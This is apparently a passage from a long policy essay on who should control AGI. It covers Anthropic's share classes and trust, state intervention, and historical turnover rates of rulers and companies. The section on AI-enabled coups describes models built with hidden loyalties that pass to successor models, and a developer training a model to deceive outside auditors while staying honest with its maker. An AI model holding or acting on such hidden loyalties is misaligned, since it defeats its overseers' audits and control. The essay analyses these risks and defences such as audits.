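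Another objection is that supporters of private control want companies to hold AGI because they distrust the government, yet they count on the government to seize a company that becomes too powerful. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the government will make its developers accept a subordinate position. If Anthropic refused, he says, the government would either destroy it or remove Dario Amodei, its chief executive, because "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". Forethought also expects the government to step in, and fears that officials would set up a state project in haste and without other countries. Private control might then only delay state control.

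The best reply is that stopping a company is different from running it. The June order took two models off the market, but it did not give the president the weights or the ability to instruct Claude. A president who wanted to use a company's AGI against political opponents would have to persuade the company or seize it. A seizure would be public and face legal limits, so the courts, Congress and the company's staff would have a chance to resist. If the state already owned the AGI, the president could order its use against opponents in private.

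The dispute over surveillance and weapons partly supports this reply. Anthropic challenged its designation in a federal appeals court. Ball cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, kept its contract with Anthropic and respected both of the company's limits. Thompson objects that nobody elected Amodei to decide what the military may do. He has a point, although a company that withholds its product has much less power than one that commands an army. A more practical weakness is that the government can turn to another supplier, so the competition that keeps any one company from dominating also makes one company's refusal easier to get around.

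Governments can also use the power to overrule capriciously. Ball complains that the government gave about 90 minutes' notice of the June export controls and kept changing its explanation for them. A law passed in advance could set out who may block a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A company has an interest in slow procedures, but critics of the industry want legislation too. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, a commentary published after the November elections, argues that no other industry may judge the safety of its own products and urges the new Democratic majorities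 in Congress to act. To answer the objection about secrecy, their law would have to cover models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

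## The case for mission trusts and long-serving founders

Some people trust neither voters nor investors to choose who controls an AGI, since both can remove a leader for reasons unrelated to safety. They think control should stay with people who have committed themselves to a mission, and that it should be hard for outsiders to dismiss them for keeping to it.

A company that delays a model as a precaution loses sales at once, while the benefit may be preventing an accident years later, which nobody would notice. Leaders who could lose their jobs in the meantime have a reason to skip the precaution. But the argument for secure leadership works only if the right people get the job and equally good people succeed them.

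Anthropic has built its legal structure around this idea. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its November listing, describes a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company told investors its structure had no direct precedent among public companies.

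Anthropic's main reason for giving its founders so much power is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. As an example of putting its mission first, the company says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. This is a fairly easy sacrifice for a company that earns its money elsewhere, so it is weak evidence that the founders would give up the lead in AI for the sake of safety.

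### Two shares that carry most of the control

Anthropic has five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters, as do the seven chip and computing companies that bought stock alongside the listing. Two other classes matter more for control, although neither entitles its owner to any of the profits.

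Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a mission trust, a body with power over a company's board that is meant to protect the company's purpose from its investors. The trust holds the Class T share, and it elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose only members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the Class F share's voting weight rises to keep that percentage. The founders therefore don't need to own much of the company to keep this majority. Their shareholdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 7 per cent of the company at its listing value.

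The trust does not run the company or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. That may be difficult because, according to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

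These rules keep investors from voting on how Anthropic uses its models, but they don't free the company from commercial pressure. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, though Zinner finds no sign that they have used these rights to influence the company. Founders who can't be outvoted still have to cover the company's costs, and a long delay for safety would be expensive.

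### Following control as the founders leave

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority decides most matters, so any four founders can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't direct it alone or with only his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

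A founder loses their place in the Founder LLC if they die, quit or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause. Suppose the founders leave one at a time and nobody replaces them.

| Founders left | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | What happens in an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No even split if everyone votes |
| 6 | 4 | At 3–3, the Class A shareholders decide |
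| 5 | 3 | No even split if everyone votes |
| 4 | 3 | At 2–2, the Class A shareholders decide |
| 3 | 2 | No even split if everyone votes |
| 2 or fewer | The share begins to expire after 90 days | – |

The first departure slightly helps the public shareholders, because three of the six remaining founders can now force a tie, which leaves the decision to those shareholders. Later departures concentrate control. Just before the founders' power starts to expire, only three founders remain, and two of them can direct a majority of the general votes.

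If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process takes about a year and a half, during which a leading model might become obsolete more than once. If the ordinary voting rule still applied during the transition, a single remaining founder could direct the share alone until it expired. The share can also end in other ways, such as the dissolution of the Founder LLC.

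The Straits Times, however, describes the transition as starting when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. If founders can pass their places to people they choose, the countdown in the table might never finish, which would be entrenchment. If they can't, the share should end within the founders' lifetimes, though that could still be decades away. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi expects the share to last until well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI advances faster than people can follow.

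Anthropic also had some choice over who counted as a founder. Ben Mann has worked there since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of the Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". There may be a good private reason for leaving him out, but the public shareholders had no say in it, and they would have none if the group later admitted someone new.

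### What the founders leave behind

When the Class F share ends, the Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The trust will still elect the other four. Control would therefore pass mainly from the founders to the trust, while investors would gain only a minority of the board. This is why thezvi concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. "Run" is a little strong for a body that appoints directors, but no other body could choose most of them.

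The board would also become staggered. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the directors would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so shareholders could replace only part of the board at each annual election. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

The Class T share might also disappear, or pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. Anthropic says it has provided for such cases to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose, but those rules give much weaker protection than the trust. Directors who must balance profit against a public benefit have wide room to favour profit, and Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake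 sue them for getting the balance wrong. People whom an AGI might harm could not sue on this ground unless they owned enough stock.

If both special shares were gone, the staggered board would be the main obstacle to a buyer. With seven directors in three groups, someone who had bought a majority of the Class A votes would normally need to win two annual elections to take four seats. That would give the board at least a year to look for another buyer or ask the government to intervene, but it would not stop a buyer who was willing to wait.

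### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. If renewals also need only a majority vote, three of the four sitting trustees could drop the fourth at the end of a term and fill both empty places with people who agreed with them.

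The best argument for letting trustees choose their own successors is that no one else can then fill the trust with allies, whether a president appointing loyalists or Amazon appointing its own executives. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees are also meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. But a group that chooses its own members can drift from its purpose with no outsider able to correct it. The trustees need only notify a board committee before they appoint someone. The committee can't veto the appointment, but one of its members, the founder Daniela Amodei, can object before the trustees make their choice.

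Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds give this some support. Ben Bernanke is a former head of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine is a national security specialist, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah praising his experience in law, governance and international affairs. A defender could reply that trustees mostly judge people, and that Bernanke has more experience of resisting political pressure than most AI researchers do. That experience would help if the trust faced an angry president, but less if the trustees had to decide whether to believe the founders' claim that a new model was safe.

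### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a serious weakness, because investors might be able to overrule the body meant to restrain them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch's reading of the company's charter, finds that the charter would strongly protect the trust once the trust had elected most of the board, but warns that the separate trust agreement might still leave a way around that protection.

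Under the rules Anthropic filed in October, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi. The employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which the founders don't receive. An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Early employees probably have the most say, because they tend to have the most stock to pledge.

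The change addresses the fear that investors would abolish the trust, but it lets the people whom the trust oversees override it. Employees would have the deciding role in a dispute between the trust and the founders. They might side with the trust if they thought the founders had become reckless, but they also work for the founders, own stock in the company and may know the trustees only by name. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is not encouraging, since most of its staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

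The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so the founders and employees could no longer combine to overrule the trust. The trust would then face less opposition inside the company than before. Whether that was welcome or dangerous would depend on how wise the trustees were.

### Whether anyone should need to be trusted this much

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, argued in November 2026 against relying on any one person's trustworthiness. Anthropic can fairly say that it doesn't, because four founders have to agree, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But seven people, two of them siblings, who left OpenAI together and have stayed united for five years may well make the same mistakes as one another. Their unity makes sudden changes of direction less likely, but four of them are also less likely to stop a fifth.

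Nobody outside the company can vote the founders out. Anthropic warns that Class A shareholders can't change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". That leaves the trust as the main internal check, and it has had little time to show whether it works. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The trust has yet to remove directors in an open conflict with the founders. The founders may have behaved well, the trustees may have settled disagreements in private, or the trustees may be reluctant to use their power.

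The record elsewhere is poor. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter studied companies that had given someone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026), reporting on their paper, counts only three such for-profit companies: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes Ben & Jerry's as a spectacular failure and says OpenAI has already melted down once. Two bad examples don't prove that the idea can't work, but they suggest that a mission written into a charter is not enough when powerful people inside or above the company want something else.

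### An older model from Denmark

Supporters of mission trusts can find better examples in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns only about 28 per cent of the shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but it has about 77 per cent of the votes. The company's founders died long ago, so it has already gone through the succession that Anthropic is still planning for.

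In October 2025 the foundation wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board did, and to do it faster. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, then became the company's chair too. The episode shows that a foundation can replace most of a board within weeks, long after the founders have gone. But the foundation acted after a steep fall in the share price, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a foundation would put its mission ahead of profit. The change also left the same man in charge of both the company and the body that oversees it.

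A government agency also supervises Danish foundations and can remove members of their boards in serious cases. Anthropic's trust had no comparable supervisor under its original terms, which allowed the company and some long-standing groups of shareholders to enforce the trust agreement. A public supervisor would answer part of the objection to self-selecting trustees, but it would also give the government a way to pressure them.

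Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies changed their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Some of the difference may arise because founders are unlikely to set up a foundation for a business that is about to fail. Long survival also carries risks in a company that holds an AGI. If Novo Nordisk's foundation chooses bad directors, patients can buy their drugs from Eli Lilly, but if a trust chose bad directors for the only company with an AGI, people might have no alternative.

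## The case that AGI would end turnover under any holder

The cases for state control, private control and mission trusts all assume that somebody can eventually replace a bad holder. Voters can choose another president, a government can overrule a company, and founders grow old. A fourth view is that AGI would end this turnover. Rulers and owners have always lost power partly because they die and partly because they need other people, who may stop obeying them. An AGI could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions, and it could do the work of the people who might have disobeyed. If so, the first holder may never be replaced, which makes the choice of that holder very important.

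### Succession as the weak point of dictatorship

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian world government could arise and last. In extracts from his draft, published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China relaxed after Mao died, and Nazi Germany lost a war within thirteen years. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

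Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader hands over power to someone who still believes in the system. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad may destroy their faith. A world government could free a regime from this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to learn from. Technology could too. In that area, he says, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

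According to Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand or more at 5 per cent. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and the number is too rough to rely on. His explanation of how such a regime could last is more useful, because it identifies what a technology would have to do to sustain one.

There is some evidence that death matters less than Caplan suggests. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cites a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both claims could be true, because most dictators probably lose power to rivals or crowds before old age would end their rule, whereas Stalin and Mao had already defeated their rivals. Sandberg's figure suggests that a typical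 ruler is limited more by his dependence on other people than by ageing, so an AGI might do more to entrench him by replacing his soldiers than by outliving him.

### How a holder's wishes could outlast the holder

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to lock in a wide range of values, good or bad. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which is a stricter standard than being able to do most intellectual work.

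Their argument starts with how a ruler's wishes could be preserved. Writing preserves only part of what a person thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a moral problem created by a new technology. An AGI could study a ruler's wishes in detail, discuss difficult cases with him while he was alive, and judge new ones after his death. Digital information also needn't decay. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of each bit of data and goes by the majority, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five, about once in 100,000. Storing the copies in different places also protects them against fires and earthquakes.

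The next step is to carry out those wishes. A human institution drifts because its staff have their own desires and each generation thinks a little differently. AGI systems could also drift as they learned, but there would be remedies that no human bureaucracy has. Operators could restart an untouched copy of the original and ask it to judge a hard case. They could brief several copies differently, let them argue, and take a vote. For routine work, they could reset each system often. A very cautious regime might ban philosophy or halt technological progress to avoid questions that its founding values couldn't settle.

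The institution must also defend itself. Forethought assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems could then outnumber everyone else and watch them closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a competing power. Such an institution could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The parts of the argument about storage and defence seem solid to the three researchers, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep to the intended values, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

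The argument so far covers what is possible, not whether anyone would do it. But a leader might have an ordinary reason to start. If AGI made wars and political upheavals happen many times faster, even a leader who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their life would need a far more stable system than any government has today. Once they had built it, making it last a few more centuries might take little extra effort.

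The same methods could preserve a succession mechanism. Forethought gives democratic decision-making in the future as one example of a value that an institution might enforce. An AGI-run system could set the date of every election and leave the result to the voters. Whether AGI ended turnover or guaranteed it would therefore depend on what the early holders chose to preserve.

### Three ways to disable a handover

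To lock anything in, someone first has to take power, or keep it when they should leave. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper identifies three risk factors, which would disable different succession mechanisms.

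**AI loyal to one leader.** A military under pressure from a rival power might replace soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that current US law might let the president command such robots without further checks, because the framers of the Constitution never considered a robot army, though he thinks this would go against what they clearly intended.

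In a state, loyal AI would prevent transfers of power that depend on disobedience, such as coups and popular uprisings. It would also weaken elections, term limits and impeachment, because these require somebody to remove a president who refuses to go. In a company, the staff could no longer force out a chief executive by threatening to leave. The directors could still vote to dismiss the chief executive, but the vote might have no effect, as Arm's directors found in China.

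A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as an attempt to convince soldiers that everyone else already supports it. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10 per cent of a country's military systems to obey the plotter while the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced human developers with AI systems could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, some of which might eventually run military equipment.

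In a state, a newly elected president would then formally hold the AGI and receive its machines and passwords, but in a crisis the system would obey somebody else. In a company, a hidden loyalty could let a founder or other previous holder keep control of the AGI after a dismissal, a sale or a bankruptcy, because anyone who bought the weights would get a system still loyal to the previous holder.

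In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a model hidden loyalties without being noticed, because the deception that developers could train in was still basic and easy to discover. Better AI would make hidden loyalties easier to create but might also make them easier to find. Davidson points out that a chief executive who built them in would have to worry that someone might invent a new test years later and run it on the stored weights.

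**Exclusive access.** A few people might have much more capable AI than anyone else. In a state, this could let a leader avoid electoral defeat without cancelling elections. A president with a huge, expert AI workforce could plan campaigns, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively, while the opposition had nothing comparable. A company with exclusive access would have no rivals able to take its customers, and could earn enough to make bankruptcy or a hostile bid unlikely.

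Exclusive access to advanced AI might even prevent the state from stepping in. Forethought imagines a company that automates all its work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. This is the most speculative of the three routes. Davidson thinks it is unclear whether exclusive access would be enough for a president who had no loyal AI in the army or the government. The obvious use for that access would be to get loyal systems installed.

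Even if any holder of AGI could end turnover, these routes are not equally open to every holder. A company's leaders have the best models before anyone else, but they must hide any loyalty they build into them. A president has to get access first, but can demand loyal systems openly and claim a legal right to them. Davidson thinks the technical hurdle is much higher for a company, though he sees considerations on both sides.

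### Would fewer holders be safer?

If every holder might entrench itself, it seems sensible to have as few holders as possible. Suppose each new holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of entrenching itself at some point in its tenure. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is then 1 − 0.98^*n*. A country that had five holders in 20 years would run a risk of about 9.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if it kept one holder throughout.

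This assumes that the risk comes with each new person. If it comes with each year instead, the number of holders makes no difference. Suppose the person holding the AGI has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming entrenched in any given year. Over 20 years, the chance of entrenchment is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent, whether one person serves all 20 years or five people serve four years each.

Estimating the risk per holder makes sense if character matters most, because each new holder could be a tyrant. Handovers may also be dangerous in themselves, since a new holder can change the keys, replace the staff and retrain the model before anyone has worked out how to restrain them. Estimating the risk per year makes more sense if opportunity matters most. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they were in a position to succeed. A war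 or a sudden jump in AI capabilities could put any incumbent in that position.

But the risk probably grows the longer someone stays in control. A long-serving holder has time to appoint loyal people, replace the others with AI and train several generations of models. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a group in power could reach permanent stability in stages, first making itself safe for a few decades and then using that time to make itself safe for centuries.

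Suppose, then, that the risk is 0.1 per cent in a holder's first year, 0.2 per cent in the second, and so on. One holder who stayed for 20 years would have about a 19 per cent chance of becoming entrenched. With five holders who served four years each, the chance that any of them became entrenched would be about 5 per cent. Turnover would now be much safer than keeping the same holder.

The best reply is that we learn about people by watching them. A founder who has passed up chances to seize power for ten years is probably safer than a stranger, so the yearly risk might fall with time. This reply has some force, but restraint with a weak system is little evidence of what the same person would do with a much stronger one, and the AI would keep improving during their tenure. The first calculation is therefore a poor reason to avoid turnover, at least while a holder still has people left to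 replace.

These calculations also treat all holders as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the first holder has a 5 per cent chance of entrenching itself each year, and any replacement has a 0.1 per cent chance. Keeping the first holder for 20 years gives a 64 per cent risk of entrenchment. Planning to replace it after four years cuts this to about 20 per cent, so the power to remove a dangerous holder matters a lot. But nearly all of the remaining risk falls in the first four years, before the handover can help. The first holder's successors would also inherit models it trained, and a hidden loyalty in those models could make the successors' good character irrelevant.

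### Why turnover might survive

Rival states are the strongest reason to doubt that AGI would end turnover. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires an institution with no serious competitor, and no government has ever had that position worldwide. As long as several powers have similar AI, a ruler whom nobody at home can remove might still lose a war. His people might also see that foreigners live better, though this would matter less if he no longer needed his people's cooperation.

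Relying on rivals as a check is dangerous, however. In its 2026 note on world government, Forethought warns that countries left out of a leading AGI project might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack. It says the project should offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Rivals may also fail to protect anyone but themselves. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, in which a leader removes the last checks on his own power, because their rulers start from such a strong position. Several entrenched rulers could coexist for a long time, each secure at home and unable to conquer the others.

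Competition between companies checks hidden loyalties in particular, because one company's models can help test and monitor another's. This competition might not last. Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to afford the largest training runs, and thinks the first to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Whether AGI would end turnover therefore depends heavily on how large a lead one project could gain and how long that lead could last.

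AI may also be too unreliable to serve a would-be dictator. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a company able to train a secretly loyal model should worry that the model was deceiving the company too. Davidson replied that the company could keep some of its tests out of training, so that the model would learn to fool outside auditors without learning to fool its maker. But he agreed that leaders who feared misalignment would hesitate to rush their AI into the army, as a coup might require.

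This protects us only if leaders recognise the danger. A president who wrongly believed his robots were loyal could still use them to seize power, and might then lose it to the AI. His rule would end, but people would not regain the ability to choose his successor.

The remaining objection is that rulers will need people for longer than this view allows. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because the rest of society wouldn't cooperate. He also thinks armies are more likely to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment than to swap each soldier for a robot. People or other AI would check the designs, and a plotter might find it very hard to make all the systems obey one person. But robots may become cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make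 enough of them.

People also have to want to resist. Forethought's 2026 note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the army. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project, so popular resistance may be a better safeguard in some places than in others.

### Making AI obey the next holder

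A handover works only if the AI obeys the successor. An AI that obeys a named person gives that person's heirs, or whoever can impersonate them, a claim to everything it controls. One that obeys an office would switch to a new president at noon on inauguration day. This solves succession but doesn't prevent entrenchment, because the AI would keep obeying a president who found a way to stay in office.

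Forethought would therefore train AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders from anyone. This is better, but leaders who outstay their term limits mostly do so legally, and an AI that followed the law would also follow an amended constitution. In a constitutional crisis, it might also have to decide between a president and a court that each claimed to have the law on their side. People may not want an AI to make that judgment, and whoever trained it would strongly influence its answer.

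Some proposed rules avoid the problem by limiting what any one person can command. Orders to a large robot force could require several officers' approval, or pass through human subordinates who might refuse. More tentatively, Forethought suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with domestic uprisings. A company could likewise require both the board and the chief executive to consent before anyone retrained the model.

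None of these rules would help if the AI had a hidden loyalty, so Forethought also proposes audits. Auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings, its training data, the code and the record of changes to that code. A company could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several places. A new holder could then check whether anyone had altered the weights since, but the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that was already present when it was taken. The external auditors that US companies are to hire under their White House accord could look for hidden loyalties, if the companies gave them enough access. Audits would work least well if one project were far ahead, because only that project would understand its own models, and the AI it used for the audit might be compromised too.

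Sharing access would make such a lead less dangerous. Forethought would share different capabilities with different groups. Advice on political strategy could go to nearly everyone, including opposition parties. Hacking tools would go first to defenders of important systems, under supervision. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research, but few people would have direct access to it. Sharing also adds risk, because each additional group with access is another that a spy or terrorist might steal from.

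A determined leader could try to remove all of these safeguards. Forethought answers that a leader would find some of them hard to remove alone. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself. But a contract is fairly weak protection if another supplier is willing to step in, as OpenAI was when the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic. Rules about whom an AI obeys would have to bind every supplier, which probably means a statute. Congress would have to pass it while presidents and chief executives still needed other people's cooperation to stay in power.

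## How often leaders and organisations are replaced

The four views on who should hold AGI all depend on how long holders last. Past rates of replacement show ordinary turnover and how far an AGI would have to change it. They can't show how long a holder of AGI would last, because no president, dictator or company has yet had one.

### Turning a yearly risk into a chance of survival

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that a leader still in office will leave it, or that an organisation still in existence will end. If this rate stays the same however long the holder has been in place, the number of survivors shrinks by the same proportion every year. The chance of lasting *t* years is then

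S(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

The average duration is 1/*h*. The half-life, the time by which half the group has gone, is 0.693/*h*.

If a group of companies has a half-life of 10 years, *h* is about 0.069, so about 71 per cent of the companies survive five years and 25 per cent survive 20. If chief executives serve eight years on average, *h* is 0.125, so about 54 per cent are still in the job after five years and 8 per cent after 20. Half of them leave within about five and a half years, which is well below the average because a few very long tenures raise it.

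If every leader served the full term under a fixed eight-year limit, average tenure would be the same as under a constant yearly risk of removal, but all of them would still be in office after five years and none after nine. For an AGI, this difference may matter more than the average. A constant yearly risk removes nearly half of all holders within five years, including good ones, but leaves about one in 12 in place after 20 years, long enough to become entrenched.

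### Presidents, dictators and chief executives

The standard dataset on national leaders is *Archigos*, by the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, which covers 1875 to 2015. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses it to measure how long dictators last. Between 1946 and 2010, dictators lasted an average of about seven years before being ousted. The risk of being ousted in a given year was about 5 per cent for monarchs and 16 to 20 per cent for military rulers. These yearly rates are a better guide to entrenchment than length of tenure because they leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions, and so measure how often people within the country removed a ruler.

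American presidents have had slightly shorter tenures. The 13 from Eisenhower to Biden served about five and a half years on average. Seven served more than five years, and none served more than eight.

Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 59 chief executive departures in 2025 in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. This is a yearly departure rate of about 12 per cent, which corresponds to an average tenure of eight years. Fortune gives a similar average of 8.5 years for 2025, down from 9.1 in 2021.

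Founders who run start-ups tend to lose the job sooner. The business scholar Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old. Founders who survive this stage can last much longer. Jensen Huang has led NVIDIA for 33 years, and at the S&P 500 rate, fewer than two chief executives in 100 would last that long.

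### Regimes and governing parties

Because a new leader may come from the same ruling group as the old one, Geddes and her co-authors also measured how long regimes lasted. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group the leaders come from, so the Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua counts as one regime although the leader changed. A regime ends when someone from outside the ruling group wins a competitive election and takes office, when force brings a different group to power, or when the rulers themselves markedly change the rules about who can lead.

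In a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes, the average regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as the average dictator. Monarchies had about a 2 per cent chance of ending in a given year, and military regimes about 13 per cent. In personalist dictatorships, where one ruler controls appointments and policy, leaders and regimes ended at similar rates, because there was seldom a party or royal family to carry on without the ruler.

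Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also changed the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. The fact that dictators are often replaced is therefore weak evidence that their subjects can end a dictatorship.

Governing parties in democracies usually change faster. The ten spells of party control of the White House that ended between 1953 and 2025 averaged just over seven years. Turnover is slower worldwide. Przeworski found that incumbents lose about one national election in five, which would give a governing party a half-life of about 12 years if elections took place every four years. The half-life in working democracies is probably shorter, since many of the elections he counted were not real contests.

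### Companies, constitutions and states

Listed companies last about as long as dictatorships. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and estimated a half-life of about 10 years, with little difference between industries. A company's risk of disappearing also depended little on its age, although it was lower in the first few years after listing.

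A company counted as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1 per cent of these deaths, bankruptcy 4.5 per cent and liquidation 3.5 per cent. Many of the rest had left the stock exchange or had no specific recorded cause. If these proportions held at every age, about 75 of every 100 companies would be gone after 20 years, about 34 of them through mergers or acquisitions and only about six through bankruptcy or liquidation.

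Constitutions last longer than companies, but not as long as many people would expect. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, studied 792 constitutions adopted since 1789. They counted a constitution as ended if a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure. Half had ended by age 18, and about 19 per cent survived to 50. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the median lifespan is 19 years.

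States are by far the most durable. According to Fazal's *State Death*, about half the states on a world map in 1816 no longer exist. If this took about two centuries, a state's average risk of ending was a little over 0.3 per cent a year. The risk has been much lower in recent decades because conquest and occupation have ended very few states since 1945. Lemke's *How States Die* uses a broader definition of a state and finds far more deaths.

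The table compares these rates. The last two columns come from the survival formula, except the figures for American presidents and parties, which are simple counts.

| Who or what | Sample and period | What counts as an ending | Rate | In place after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | The 13 from Eisenhower to Biden | Leaving office for any reason | Average 5.5 years | 54% | 0% |
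| Autocratic rulers | Countries with over 1 million people, 1946–2010 (Geddes and colleagues) | Ouster | Average 7 years | 49% | 6% |
| Monarchs among them | As above | Ouster, excluding natural death and foreign invasion | 5% a year | 77% | 36% |
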